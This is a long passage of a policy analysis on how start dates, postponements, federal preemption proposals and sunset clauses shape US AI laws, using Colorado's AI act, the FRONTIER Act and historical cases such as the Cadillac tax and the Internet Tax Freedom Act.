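On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to stop him enforcing SB 24-205. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), which reproduces the court docket, xAI argued that the law violated its freedom of speech, among other constitutional claims. It also objected that the law exempted efforts to increase diversity from its definition of discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, arguing that the law pushed companies to treat people differently by race and sex. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* predicted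 that the intervention might prompt another attempt to amend or postpone the law, and legislators introduced the replacement a week later.

No judge has ruled on these arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the parties agreed to a pause, citing the chance that legislators would soon replace the law. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered Weiser not to investigate or penalise violations of SB 24-205, or of any law replacing it that session. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. As of 16 November the docket showed no such request.

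The order therefore also covers SB 26-189. As worded, it protects every company, not only xAI. If Weiser adopts final rules on 20 December 2026, xAI files on 17 January 2027, and the court takes three months to rule, the pause will end on about 1 May, and nobody can be penalised for violations in the new law's first four months. If Weiser never adopted the rules, xAI's time limit for filing would never start and the pause would continue, even though the law's start date is fixed.

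According to some guides published for companies in June 2026, the 2024 law was about to apply. This reading has a basis in the text of SB 26-189, which postpones nearly all of its own provisions, apparently including the repeal of the 2024 provisions, until 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the 2024 duties therefore came into effect on 30 June. But only the attorney general could enforce them, and the order prevented that, so Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, reasonably calls the 2024 act "never implemented".

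### A request for twelve more months

SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to write rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day its main duties begin. Attorney General Weiser published a draft on 11 August and took comments until a hearing on 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The act doesn't make its start conditional on these rules, so late rules wouldn't postpone the duties in the statute itself. Davis Polk, however, describes the law's start as conditional on the rules being ready.

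The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, asked for more time twice. In September, its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for either a grace period after the final rules or a promise of lenient enforcement. Weiser's office then offered lenient enforcement, promising in a letter accompanying a revised draft on 6 October to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapted.

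On 26 October the Chamber asked for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) proposed that the rules' obligations begin at least twelve months after final publication, or that the rules include a grace period or staged dates starting with the most important duties. He objected that a policy statement doesn't bind future enforcement and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. Technology and banking groups also complained about the tight schedule at a hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. At the same hearing, the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

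The Chamber asked for more after Weiser had granted one of its two original requests, which is some reason for suspicion. But its complaint about the promise is correct. Weiser is also term-limited, and his successor takes office in January 2027, days after the duties begin.

The case for a whole year's delay is weaker. The act gives a company 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Businesses large enough to fall under California's privacy law are also preparing for similar rules there, which start on the same day. Small businesses have a better case for the delay, because Colorado's law has no size threshold and California's does.

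If Weiser published final rules in December 2026 and accepted the twelve-month delay, the obligations in the rules would start in December 2027, after the next legislative session had ended. The statute's duties would still begin on time, since he can't change its effective date. Companies would have to explain decisions without detailed rules on how to do it, and their lobbyists would have another session to argue that the law was unworkable without those rules.

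### Rules that a new president inherits

Agency rules are easier to undo in this interval than statutes, because an agency can withdraw its own rule without a legislative vote. In the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, in January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which covered exports of advanced AI chips. It let close allies buy chips almost freely, limited sales to most other countries and kept the existing bans on sales to countries such as China. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies had 120 days to prepare, until 15 May.

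On 13 May the department, now under Donald Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had argued that the limits would push countries towards Chinese suppliers, and the department called the rule bureaucratic and damaging to diplomacy. It promised a replacement but gave no date. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, where American companies were announcing large chip sales.

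The 120 days probably didn't decide the outcome, since a president who disliked the rule could also have withdrawn it in its second year. But by then chip sellers would have obtained licences, and governments would have signed agreements with Washington to get better treatment. Withdrawing the rule two days before compliance was due disrupted very little.

Since Ronald Reagan in 1981, each president who has taken over from the other party has used this interval, beginning with some form of regulatory freeze. In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop issuing rules, withdraw those not yet published, and consider postponing by 60 days published rules that had not yet taken effect. The diffusion rule had formally taken effect on 13 January, although compliance wasn't due until May, so the postponement instruction didn't clearly cover it and Commerce needed to act separately.

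Congress can also cancel recent agency rules under the Congressional Review Act if the president agrees. If an agency submits a rule to Congress with fewer than 60 working days left in the annual session, the next session gets a new chance to cancel it under the act's fast procedure. Congress meets on so few days that this look-back period spans several months. In early 2025 it reached back to August 2024, and the new Congress cancelled more than a dozen rules that year. An agency that wants an AI rule to survive a change of party in January 2029 should therefore submit it by about the summer of 2028.

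Such a cancellation also lasts longer than a withdrawal. The agency can't issue a rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it, whereas Commerce could reissue the diffusion rule without one. The look-back also applies to rules already in force, so a short interval before the application date doesn't protect a rule issued late in a presidency.

### A tax that never applied

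The best-known example outside AI is the "Cadillac tax" in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. It would have imposed a 40% tax on the cost of an employer's health plan above a threshold, initially $10,200 for one person. Many economists supported it because untaxed benefits encourage needlessly expensive plans. Employers and trade unions opposed it.

The Affordable Care Act, which Obama signed on 23 March 2010, included a tax on high-cost employer health plans that was to begin in 2013. A companion law signed a week later moved the start to 2018. Congress postponed it to 2020 in 2015, and to 2022 in January 2018. The House voted 419 to 6 for repeal in July 2019, and Congress repealed the tax that December, before anyone had paid it, giving up roughly $200 billion in revenue over ten years.

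Congress repealed the Affordable Care Act's tax on expensive employer health plans in December 2019, before it took effect. This fits the idea that laws are vulnerable before they apply, but other parts of the act complicate it. The same 2019 law repealed the act's tax on medical devices, which companies had paid from 2013 to 2015 before Congress suspended it. The act's insurance subsidies and expanded public coverage started in 2014, and by 2017 about 20 million people had gained insurance. That year the Senate rejected a repeal bill by 51 votes to 49.

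The coverage probably survived because millions of people would have noticed its loss. The taxes had no comparable group of defenders, whether or not they had taken effect. This suggests that an early start helps an AI law most when its first duties provide benefits that people will notice. An incident report that only a regulator reads may do little to make a law popular, although it can provide evidence for keeping the law.

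### Laws that survived postponement

Repealed laws are easy to remember as victims of delay, so they say little without cases that went the other way.

| Law | First start date | Postponed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac tax | 2013 | Three times, to 2022 | Congress repealed it before it applied |
| US audits of small listed companies' financial controls | 2005 | Repeatedly, to 2010 | Congress exempted these companies before the duty applied |
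| Affordable Care Act's insurance duty on employers | 2014 | To 2015, or 2016 for medium-sized firms | Applied and still in force |
| EU rules on medical devices | 2020 | To 2021 | Applied, with longer transitions for older devices |
| Brazil's data protection law | February 2020 | To August 2020 | Began that September |
| REAL ID, US standards for identity cards | 2008 | Repeatedly, to 2025 | Airports began enforcing it in May 2025 |

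Postponed laws are not always repealed, though we can't tell from these cases how often they are. The REAL ID standards took effect at airports 20 years after Congress passed them. In several cases where the law survived, it was delayed because of a practical problem that was later solved. The US Treasury postponed the employers' duty so that it could simplify reporting, and the EU postponed its device rules because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

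The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 comes closest to a comparison of shorter and longer delays within one law. Passed after the Enron accounting scandal, it required outside auditors to check listed companies' financial controls. Large companies began complying in 2004 and still do. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for the smallest companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. However, the audits cost small companies far more relative to their size, so Congress might have exempted them even if they had started on time.

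Brazil's legislature resisted a delay to the country's data protection law. In April 2020 President Jair Bolsonaro issued a temporary measure to postpone the law to May 2021. The measure needed congressional approval to last, and the Senate removed the postponement that August. The law began to apply within weeks.

### Ways to protect the interval

The simplest remedy is a shorter interval, but the number of legislative sessions within it matters more than its length. California's SB 53 had an interval of about three months, and the legislature was in recess throughout, so it couldn't have amended the law. Colorado's first interval was 20 months and contained a full regular session as well as the special one. A three-month interval is reasonable for a few large developers that already write safety plans. It would be harsh for every landlord and employer in a state, and legislators who allow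 too little time to prepare may end up postponing the law.

Staging duties means starting the cheap ones early and the expensive ones later. Colorado could have required notices to consumers from January 2025 and left impact assessments until 2026. By the special session, people would have been receiving notices for months and legislators would have had some evidence about how businesses coped. But staging also gives opponents the most time to organise against the hardest duties, because those start last. The EU staged its AI Act in this way, and when it postponed the hardest duties, the ones that had already begun stayed in force.

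An alternative is to start every duty on time and delay only the fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers both "high-impact" uses of AI and the most powerful models. The government announced that it wouldn't impose fines for at least a year. Companies still had to begin labelling AI-generated content and preparing risk measures, and the money they spent on this makes repeal less attractive.

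The largest fine under Korea's law is 30 million won, about $20,000, so a large company loses little by ignoring it even after the grace period ends. The ministry in charge also said it would generally hold off on investigations except in serious cases, which removes some of the pressure to comply. The grace period is "at least a year" with no end date, so the ministry can extend it without a vote.

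Brazil fixed the end date in law. The duties began in September 2020 and fines in August 2021, and postponing the fines further would have required new legislation. Colorado's 60-day chance to fix violations also expires on a set date, 1 January 2030, so businesses that want to keep it will have to win a vote. Weiser's promise of leniency has no end date and no legal force.

For agency rules, Congress can prohibit weakening from the moment a rule is published. In January 2001, Bill Clinton's Energy Department published a rule raising the minimum efficiency of central air conditioners by 30%, starting in 2006. George W. Bush's administration postponed the rule's effective date, then replaced the rule with one requiring a 20% increase. An appeals court restored the stricter standard in 2004 because Congress had barred the department from weakening a published efficiency standard, and manufacturers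 had to meet it from January 2006. A similar clause could have stopped Commerce from replacing the diffusion rule with a looser one. It would also prevent an agency from relaxing an AI threshold that turned out to be a mistake, a serious drawback for a fast-changing technology. The clause would bind only the agency, since a later Congress could repeal it along with the rule.

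## Moratoria and temporary preemption

The Colorado legislature could postpone only Colorado's law, but Congress can stop the AI laws of all fifty states with one law, because the US Constitution makes federal law override conflicting state law. Members of Congress proposed five versions of such a law between May 2025 and September 2026, and the first three had an end date.

### What binds a company in the meantime

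A moratorium bans making or enforcing a kind of rule for a set period and puts nothing in that rule's place. Preemption means federal law overrides state law on the same subject, often with a federal rule replacing the state one. If Congress temporarily bars states from requiring safety plans, developers have no duty to write them until the ban ends, unless Congress requires the plans itself.

A federal rule can also leave room for stricter state rules. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so California can set a higher minimum. A ceiling prevents states from adding requirements, and the AI proposals are ceilings for the subjects they cover.

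State laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress preempts them, so companies that dislike them need a majority in Congress and their supporters can wait. Once a moratorium passes, companies have no state duties for as long as it lasts, and Congress can put off writing a federal rule without any state filling the gap. When the moratorium expires, states regain their power unless Congress votes to extend it.

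### Ten years, then five

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the ban covered laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but exempted laws that make AI easier to use. The ban came with no federal safety rules.

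The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. About two weeks later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said she hadn't known about the AI clause and would have voted no.

The Senate considered the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually required to end debate. Every provision in a reconciliation bill must mainly concern money, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband funding. Forty attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the ban.

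On 29 June Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws that protect children or people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws didn't unduly burden AI. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

Halving the ban's length didn't address the main objections, that it covered too much and that nothing replaced the state laws. The 99 votes for removal overstate the opposition, though, because supporters had nothing to gain from a public defeat once the compromise had collapsed. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban.

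### Why a must-pass bill suits such a clause

A must-pass bill is one that Congress can't easily let fail, such as a spending bill or the yearly defence bill, which has become law every year for more than six decades. A preemption clause in a must-pass bill becomes law unless its opponents organise to remove it, whereas a separate preemption bill fails if nobody schedules it. Opponents have little time to organise because leaders often settle the final text in private and publish it only days before the vote. Members who still object must accept the clause or vote against the whole bill, which in the case of the defence bill includes soldiers' pay.

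The defence bill for 2027 covers much more than defence. The 8 December text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a water projects act and a forestry act. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators also wanted to add an exemption from competition law for AI. None of the bill's nine division titles mentions AI, although one is "Other Matters".

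In November 2025, Republicans circulated new language to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add it to the defence bill, and President Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. Members of both parties objected, and leaders left the clause out of the bill in December.

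Both attempts failed, which suggests that attaching a clause to a must-pass bill works best when few people notice the clause or object to it. A clause with determined opponents puts the whole bill at risk, so leaders who need the bill have good reason to drop the clause. The defence bill also needs votes from both parties in the Senate, which makes it a less suitable vehicle for a partisan clause than a budget bill.

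### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to draft a law creating one national framework.

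An order of this kind can't override a state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order. EPIC's claim that no agency can erase state AI laws needs qualifying, because an agency can sometimes preempt state law if Congress has given it power over the subject. But Congress hasn't given any agency general power over AI development, so by default a state law stays in force after the order until a court blocks it.

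Lawsuits can still delay a law without a ruling. The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado four months after the order. For companies in Colorado, the agreed pause worked much like a moratorium, although no legislature had voted for one.

### Three years in exchange for federal duties

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the 2025 moratorium. In 2026 he looked for a Democrat to sponsor a preemption bill with him and took months to persuade Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, reports that Trahan decided to support a bill after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

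On 4 June the two published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay licensed auditors to check it. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

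In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal duties on transparency and audits would also expire after three years if nobody acted.

People disagreed about which state laws the draft covered. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another California law on labelling AI content. Bullock expects the list to be longer. The draft covers laws "specifically regulating" development, a phrase that no existing preemption law uses. In similar cases, courts have looked at what a state law does as well as what it says. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down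 a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. On this reading, the draft would also preempt Texas's AI law and Colorado's replacement law of 2026. It might also preempt some laws that protect children from harmful chatbots, if companies can comply only by changing how they train a model.

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would preempt only state duties on developers about transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a press release carried by Capitol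 Releases.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that those state laws don't contain.

But the sponsors dropped the end date, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticises in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. ARI also points out that the preemption would start at once, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. During those years no state could require the audits either, although Illinois has already passed a law that does.

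*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report that majority leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate Senate bill for the most advanced models. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. It would also override state laws, but the negotiators had not published a text, so outsiders could not check which laws it would override or for how long.

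| Proposal | State laws it would stop | Federal duties on developers | What happens at the end if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | None | States can enforce their laws again after ten years |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | The same, with exemptions, as a condition on broadband funding | None | States can enforce their laws again after five years |
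| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | After three years the ban on state laws ends, and so do the main federal duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic risk | Similar, with emergency orders | The ban on state laws has no end date |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unpublished | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks | Unpublished |

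### Where matters stand in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these proposals, so state AI laws remain in force except where a court or a state has suspended them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Smith predicts that state laws will continue to differ but that a federal standard may follow. Trump could veto any bill, and Londono (2026), in the Cato Institute article *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that threat to push the new Congress towards light regulation. In June, the White House offered to support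 federal laws on online safety, digital imitations of people and age checks in exchange for preemption of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.

Supporters of preemption have had to concede more since 2025, when they offered nothing in return and lost 99 to 1. A year later, Obernolte agreed to audits, fines and emergency orders. The moratorium's defeat probably helped bring about these concessions, because it left in force the state laws that made companies want a federal bill. The growing hacking abilities of AI models also helped by changing minds in both parties.

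### Conflicting rules and national competitiveness

Supporters of preemption argue that developers train a model once and offer it everywhere, so fifty sets of rules for one product waste money. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations while keeping the United States ahead. Thierer's concern about the cost to small developers applies here too. There is also a democratic argument that if every company follows California's rules nationwide, people in Ohio live under rules made by legislators they can't vote out.

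State laws on frontier safety don't yet conflict much. The definitions and main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws are nearly identical. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a company that always meets the shortest one satisfies all three. The heaviest duties apply only to big companies, so they hardly affect startups. Laws on how businesses use AI, for example in hiring, differ more, but the federal proposals of 2026 mostly leave those laws in place. Supporters of preemption can fairly reply that legislators in fifty states will keep adding rules, and that it is easier to prevent a patchwork than to remove one.

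The claim about competitiveness depends on how burdensome compliance is. Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a short and general safety plan. A duty this light is unlikely to put the United States behind China. A state licensing system that delayed releases for months would be a greater burden, but no state has passed one.

A stronger argument for federal rules, from Bullock, is that states lack the capacity to enforce good ones. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to set standards for them. Since developers choose and pay their own auditors, he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could license auditors and set minimum standards.

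The federal government can also act without a statute. Bullock describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. If Congress does nothing, companies may face state laws as well as improvised federal decisions that they have no clear procedure for contesting.

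### Losing the only active lawmakers

Opponents of preemption reply that only state legislatures in the country have passed AI safety rules. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of AI bills in both chambers, but Congress has enacted nothing comparable to SB 53. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the June draft "turns it into a federal ceiling", meaning today's minimum protection would become the maximum.

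*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the states as laboratories that have tried many kinds of AI law. The strictest bills failed, and modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. This weakens the complaint that states are regulating recklessly, but it also means the laws at stake are fairly weak.

Bullock thinks the June draft would do the most harm by blocking laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects that as AI becomes more capable, states will pass laws that were politically impossible in 2026. He calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks it would do more harm than good as written, because Congress might not improve it for years. He would accept a bill that removed only the state laws that the federal rules replace, and he thinks most people working on AI safety would support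 such a bill or stay neutral.

The FRONTIER Act comes close to that exchange, but its duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The summary from Trahan's office says officials could raise this threshold but doesn't mention a power to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them, and companies could argue that the act prevents states from regulating them.

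### What an end date protects

An end date is valuable because states regain their power without having to win a vote in Congress. Existing state laws would probably take effect again too, because preemption makes them unenforceable but doesn't repeal them. The Supreme Court decided a similar case in 1886, after Congress had repealed a federal bankruptcy act that had suspended state insolvency laws. It held that Louisiana's law applied again without being reenacted.

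But the revived law would be out of date. The June draft stops states from "establishing" laws on AI development as well as enforcing them, so California probably couldn't update SB 53 during the three years. In that time, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 35-fold if it kept doubling every seven months, or about 360-fold if it doubled every 129 days. State legislators would also have had little reason to keep funding the staff meant to enforce the law.

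Legislative calendars can prolong the effect of a temporary ban on state laws. If Congress had enacted the draft on 4 June 2026, the day it came out, the ban would end on 4 June 2029, about a week after the close of Texas's regular legislative session. The next regular session starts in January 2031, so unless the governor called a special session, Texas would go without new rules on AI development for about four and a half years.

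The federal duties matter most while state laws are preempted. California requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked such requirements for ten years with no federal duty in their place, and reviving the law in 2035 couldn't have made up for the warnings missed in the meantime. The June draft contained a similar federal duty, so much less would have been lost.

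### A three-year ban that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred state and local governments for three years from taxing internet access or taxing online sales more heavily than other sales. Congress passed it as part of a large spending bill. It was a moratorium in the strict sense because it did not replace state and local taxes with a federal one. It also created a commission to study the subject, but its members couldn't reach the two-thirds majority needed to recommend a policy on the main questions.

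| When the ban was due to end | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | Missed the date by five weeks, then extended the ban to November 2003 |
| November 2003 | Missed the date by 13 months, then extended the ban to November 2007 and backdated the extension |
| November 2007 | Extended the ban to November 2014, one day before it ended |
| November 2014 | Passed several short extensions in spending bills, up to October 2016 |
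| October 2016 | Made the ban permanent in February 2016, in a bill on customs enforcement |

The ban lapsed by default twice, and states regained the power to tax. This helped them little, because a state that introduced a tax during the 13-month gap risked having Congress cancel it retroactively. In 2004 Congress also widened the ban to cover more of the telephone services that carried broadband.

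The act was less restrictive of existing state laws than the June draft would have been. States that already taxed internet access in 1998 could continue, and seven still did in 2016. But when Congress made the ban permanent, it also ended their exemption from mid-2020, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated would cost them several hundred million dollars a year.

The act's end dates gave its opponents some leverage. Several senators wanted to let states collect sales tax from online shops, and they tried to attach this proposal to an extension. In 2016 they let the permanent ban pass after Senate leaders promised a separate vote on their bill, which Congress never enacted.

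This is only one case, and a tax on internet access was unusually easy to oppose. Households would have seen it on their bills, so voting against an extension looked like voting for a new tax. Few voters would notice the loss of a state's AI safety law, but the 2025 Senate vote suggests that legislators expect some to object.

Credit reporting is a closer match for the June draft. In 1996 Congress preempted several kinds of state law on credit reports until January 2004, while keeping federal rules in place. Banks and credit bureaus wanted to avoid fifty different sets of state rules, and in December 2003 Congress made the preemption permanent. The same law gave everyone a free credit report each year and new protections against identity theft. The preemption lasted, as it did for internet taxes, but its approaching expiration helped consumer advocates win these provisions.

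Some temporary bans end. Congress banned new oil leases in much of the country's coastal waters one year at a time from the early 1980s until 2008, when it let the ban lapse amid high fuel prices. That ban restricted the oil industry, which wanted it to end, whereas the companies that would benefit from AI preemption would ask Congress to extend the preemption.

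## Sunset clauses and expiring mandates

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it. Renewal takes a new law, which in the US both chambers of Congress must pass and the president must normally sign. If Congress does nothing, a ban on state AI laws that has a sunset clause will end, which helps people who want those laws. A safety duty with a sunset clause will also end, which helps the companies it binds.

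Whether a sunset clause protects people therefore depends on what expires. In the table, "exemption" means any rule that frees a company from a duty, a penalty or a lawsuit.

| Type of law | What happens if nobody acts | Who usually gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duty with an end date | The duty ends | Companies it binds | The AI testing programme in a 2025 Senate bill, which would end after seven years |
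| Safety duty with no end date | The duty continues | People it protects | California's SB 53 |
| Exemption with an end date | The exemption ends | People it leaves unprotected | Colorado's 60-day chance for companies to fix violations, which ends in 2030 |
| Exemption with no end date | The exemption continues | Exempt companies | Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what users post |

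Opponents of a permanent exemption sometimes try to set an end date for it. A draft AI bill from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a "Sunset Section 230 Act", which would repeal online platforms' liability shield.

Some exemptions also protect the public. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 frees companies from some lawsuits when they warn each other about hackers, so its expiry is bad for the companies and their customers.

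### Why opponents accept a temporary law

Congress has passed temporary laws since it began. Its first important law, the tariff act of 1789, was set to expire in 1796. Gersen (2007) recounts in *Temporary Legislation* that some members thought the end date unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the act. Elbridge Gerry replied that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block a repeal.

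Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in their default, but that this matters a great deal because passing any law is so costly. He values a law that brings someone $v$ a year at $v/(1-\delta)$ if it lasts forever, where $\delta$ is what next year's dollar is worth today. The same arithmetic works for a law that costs a company $v$ a year. If the law ends every $T$ years and has a chance $p$ of renewal each time, the company's expected cost is this fraction of the cost of a permanent law:

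$$\frac{1-\delta^{T}}{1-p\,\delta^{T}}$$

With a seven-year term and $\delta = 0.95$, a company that is sure the law will lapse expects to pay 30% of the cost of a permanent law. That share rises to 46% if the company thinks renewal has a 50% chance, and to 81% if it thinks the chance is 90%.

An end date is therefore a real concession only if renewal is uncertain. It works best as a compromise when the two sides disagree about $p$. If supporters think renewal is 90% likely and opponents think it is 50% likely, opponents believe they have more than halved the cost, while supporters believe they have given up about a fifth of the benefit. The law passes because both sides accept this trade, although at least one has misjudged the chance of renewal.

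A temporary law may also be easier to defend in its early years. Opponents have little reason to spend money on repealing a law in its second year if it expires in its third. Gersen expects this effect to be weak for a ten-year law, which opponents will treat as permanent until its expiry date gets close.

### Whether renewal improves a law

Gersen thinks end dates are most useful for new risks, and Gersen's reasons all apply to AI. The first version of a law on a new risk is likely to be wrong, and an end date makes legislators decide again when they know more. By then, any panic that produced the law has had time to subside. Lobbyists who will be back in a few years also have more reason to tell the truth, since legislators can punish them for lying.

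But legislators have to use what they learn. Gersen describes how Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain groups of workers and made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Congress did, however, let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen found that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry was the norm, though he relied on individual cases rather than a systematic count.

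An end date can also distort the evidence about whether a law works. A company that expects a duty to lapse has reason to do as little as possible to comply. An AI developer might, for example, hire contractors for seven years of required tests instead of building its own testing team. When the renewal debate comes, the duty will seem to have achieved little, and legislators may end a law that would have worked if companies had expected it to last.

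Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, rejects most of the case for end dates, arguing that they don't deliver the budget discipline supporters promise and don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Her earlier work on the tax code describes how Congress enacts many tax breaks for short periods and renews them in batches, so the companies that benefit must lobby and donate again each time. Legislators who receive the donations have a reason to keep the breaks temporary.

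Companies that benefit from a tax break reliably ask for its renewal, but hardly anyone has a similar financial interest in renewing a duty to test AI models, except perhaps the auditors who do the testing.

In Oh's model (*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, 2015), renewal of a temporary law depends on whether certain key legislators find the permanent policy that would return at its expiry acceptable. The quality of the temporary law doesn't matter. If an AI testing duty expires and leaves no rules, a senator who never wanted rules can wait. The same senator may vote for renewal if expiry would bring back something worse for the industry.

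### Expiring laws fill the calendar

Expiry reliably gets an issue onto the agenda. Adler and Wilkerson explain in *Agenda Scarcity, Problem Solving, and Temporary Legislation* (2013) that expiring programmes get priority because the alternative is no policy at all. They found that recurring issues made up a substantial share of bills introduced, bills passed and recorded votes in the House of Representatives. A Senate committee staff member they quote put the share of time spent on expiring legislation at 90%.

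*Congress works better than many think, new research shows* (2012), a university press release about a book on Congress, reports the finding that expiry dates are the best predictors of when big policy changes happen. Lobbyists know the dates years ahead and plan for them. Congress has had less success with immigration and energy, which have no recurring dates.

This doesn't prove that end dates cause reform. Legislators may put end dates on laws they already expect to revise. The two researchers also accept that Congress sometimes renews a law unchanged because the parties can't agree.

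A federal AI law with an end date would get a guaranteed place on the agenda, but until one exists, AI bills have to compete with renewals of expiring laws for time. In early June 2026 the House had about a month of working days left before November, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP faces growing legislative backlog ahead of midterms* (2026). It still had to deal with government funding, a highway bill, a farm bill and an extension of a surveillance law. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it in July.

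### What state sunset reviews ended

The largest body of evidence on sunset clauses comes from US states, which began putting end dates on whole agencies in the 1970s. Colorado was first, in 1976, and Texas followed in 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does "Sunset" mean?* explains that a Texas agency closes on its end date unless the legislature passes a bill to keep it open, usually for 12 more years. The commission, made up mostly of legislators, reviews each agency before that date.

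*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015) collects the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission publishes the state's totals since 1977 in *Impact of Sunset Reviews*.

| Reviews | Number | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 states | 505 | 104 | 21% |
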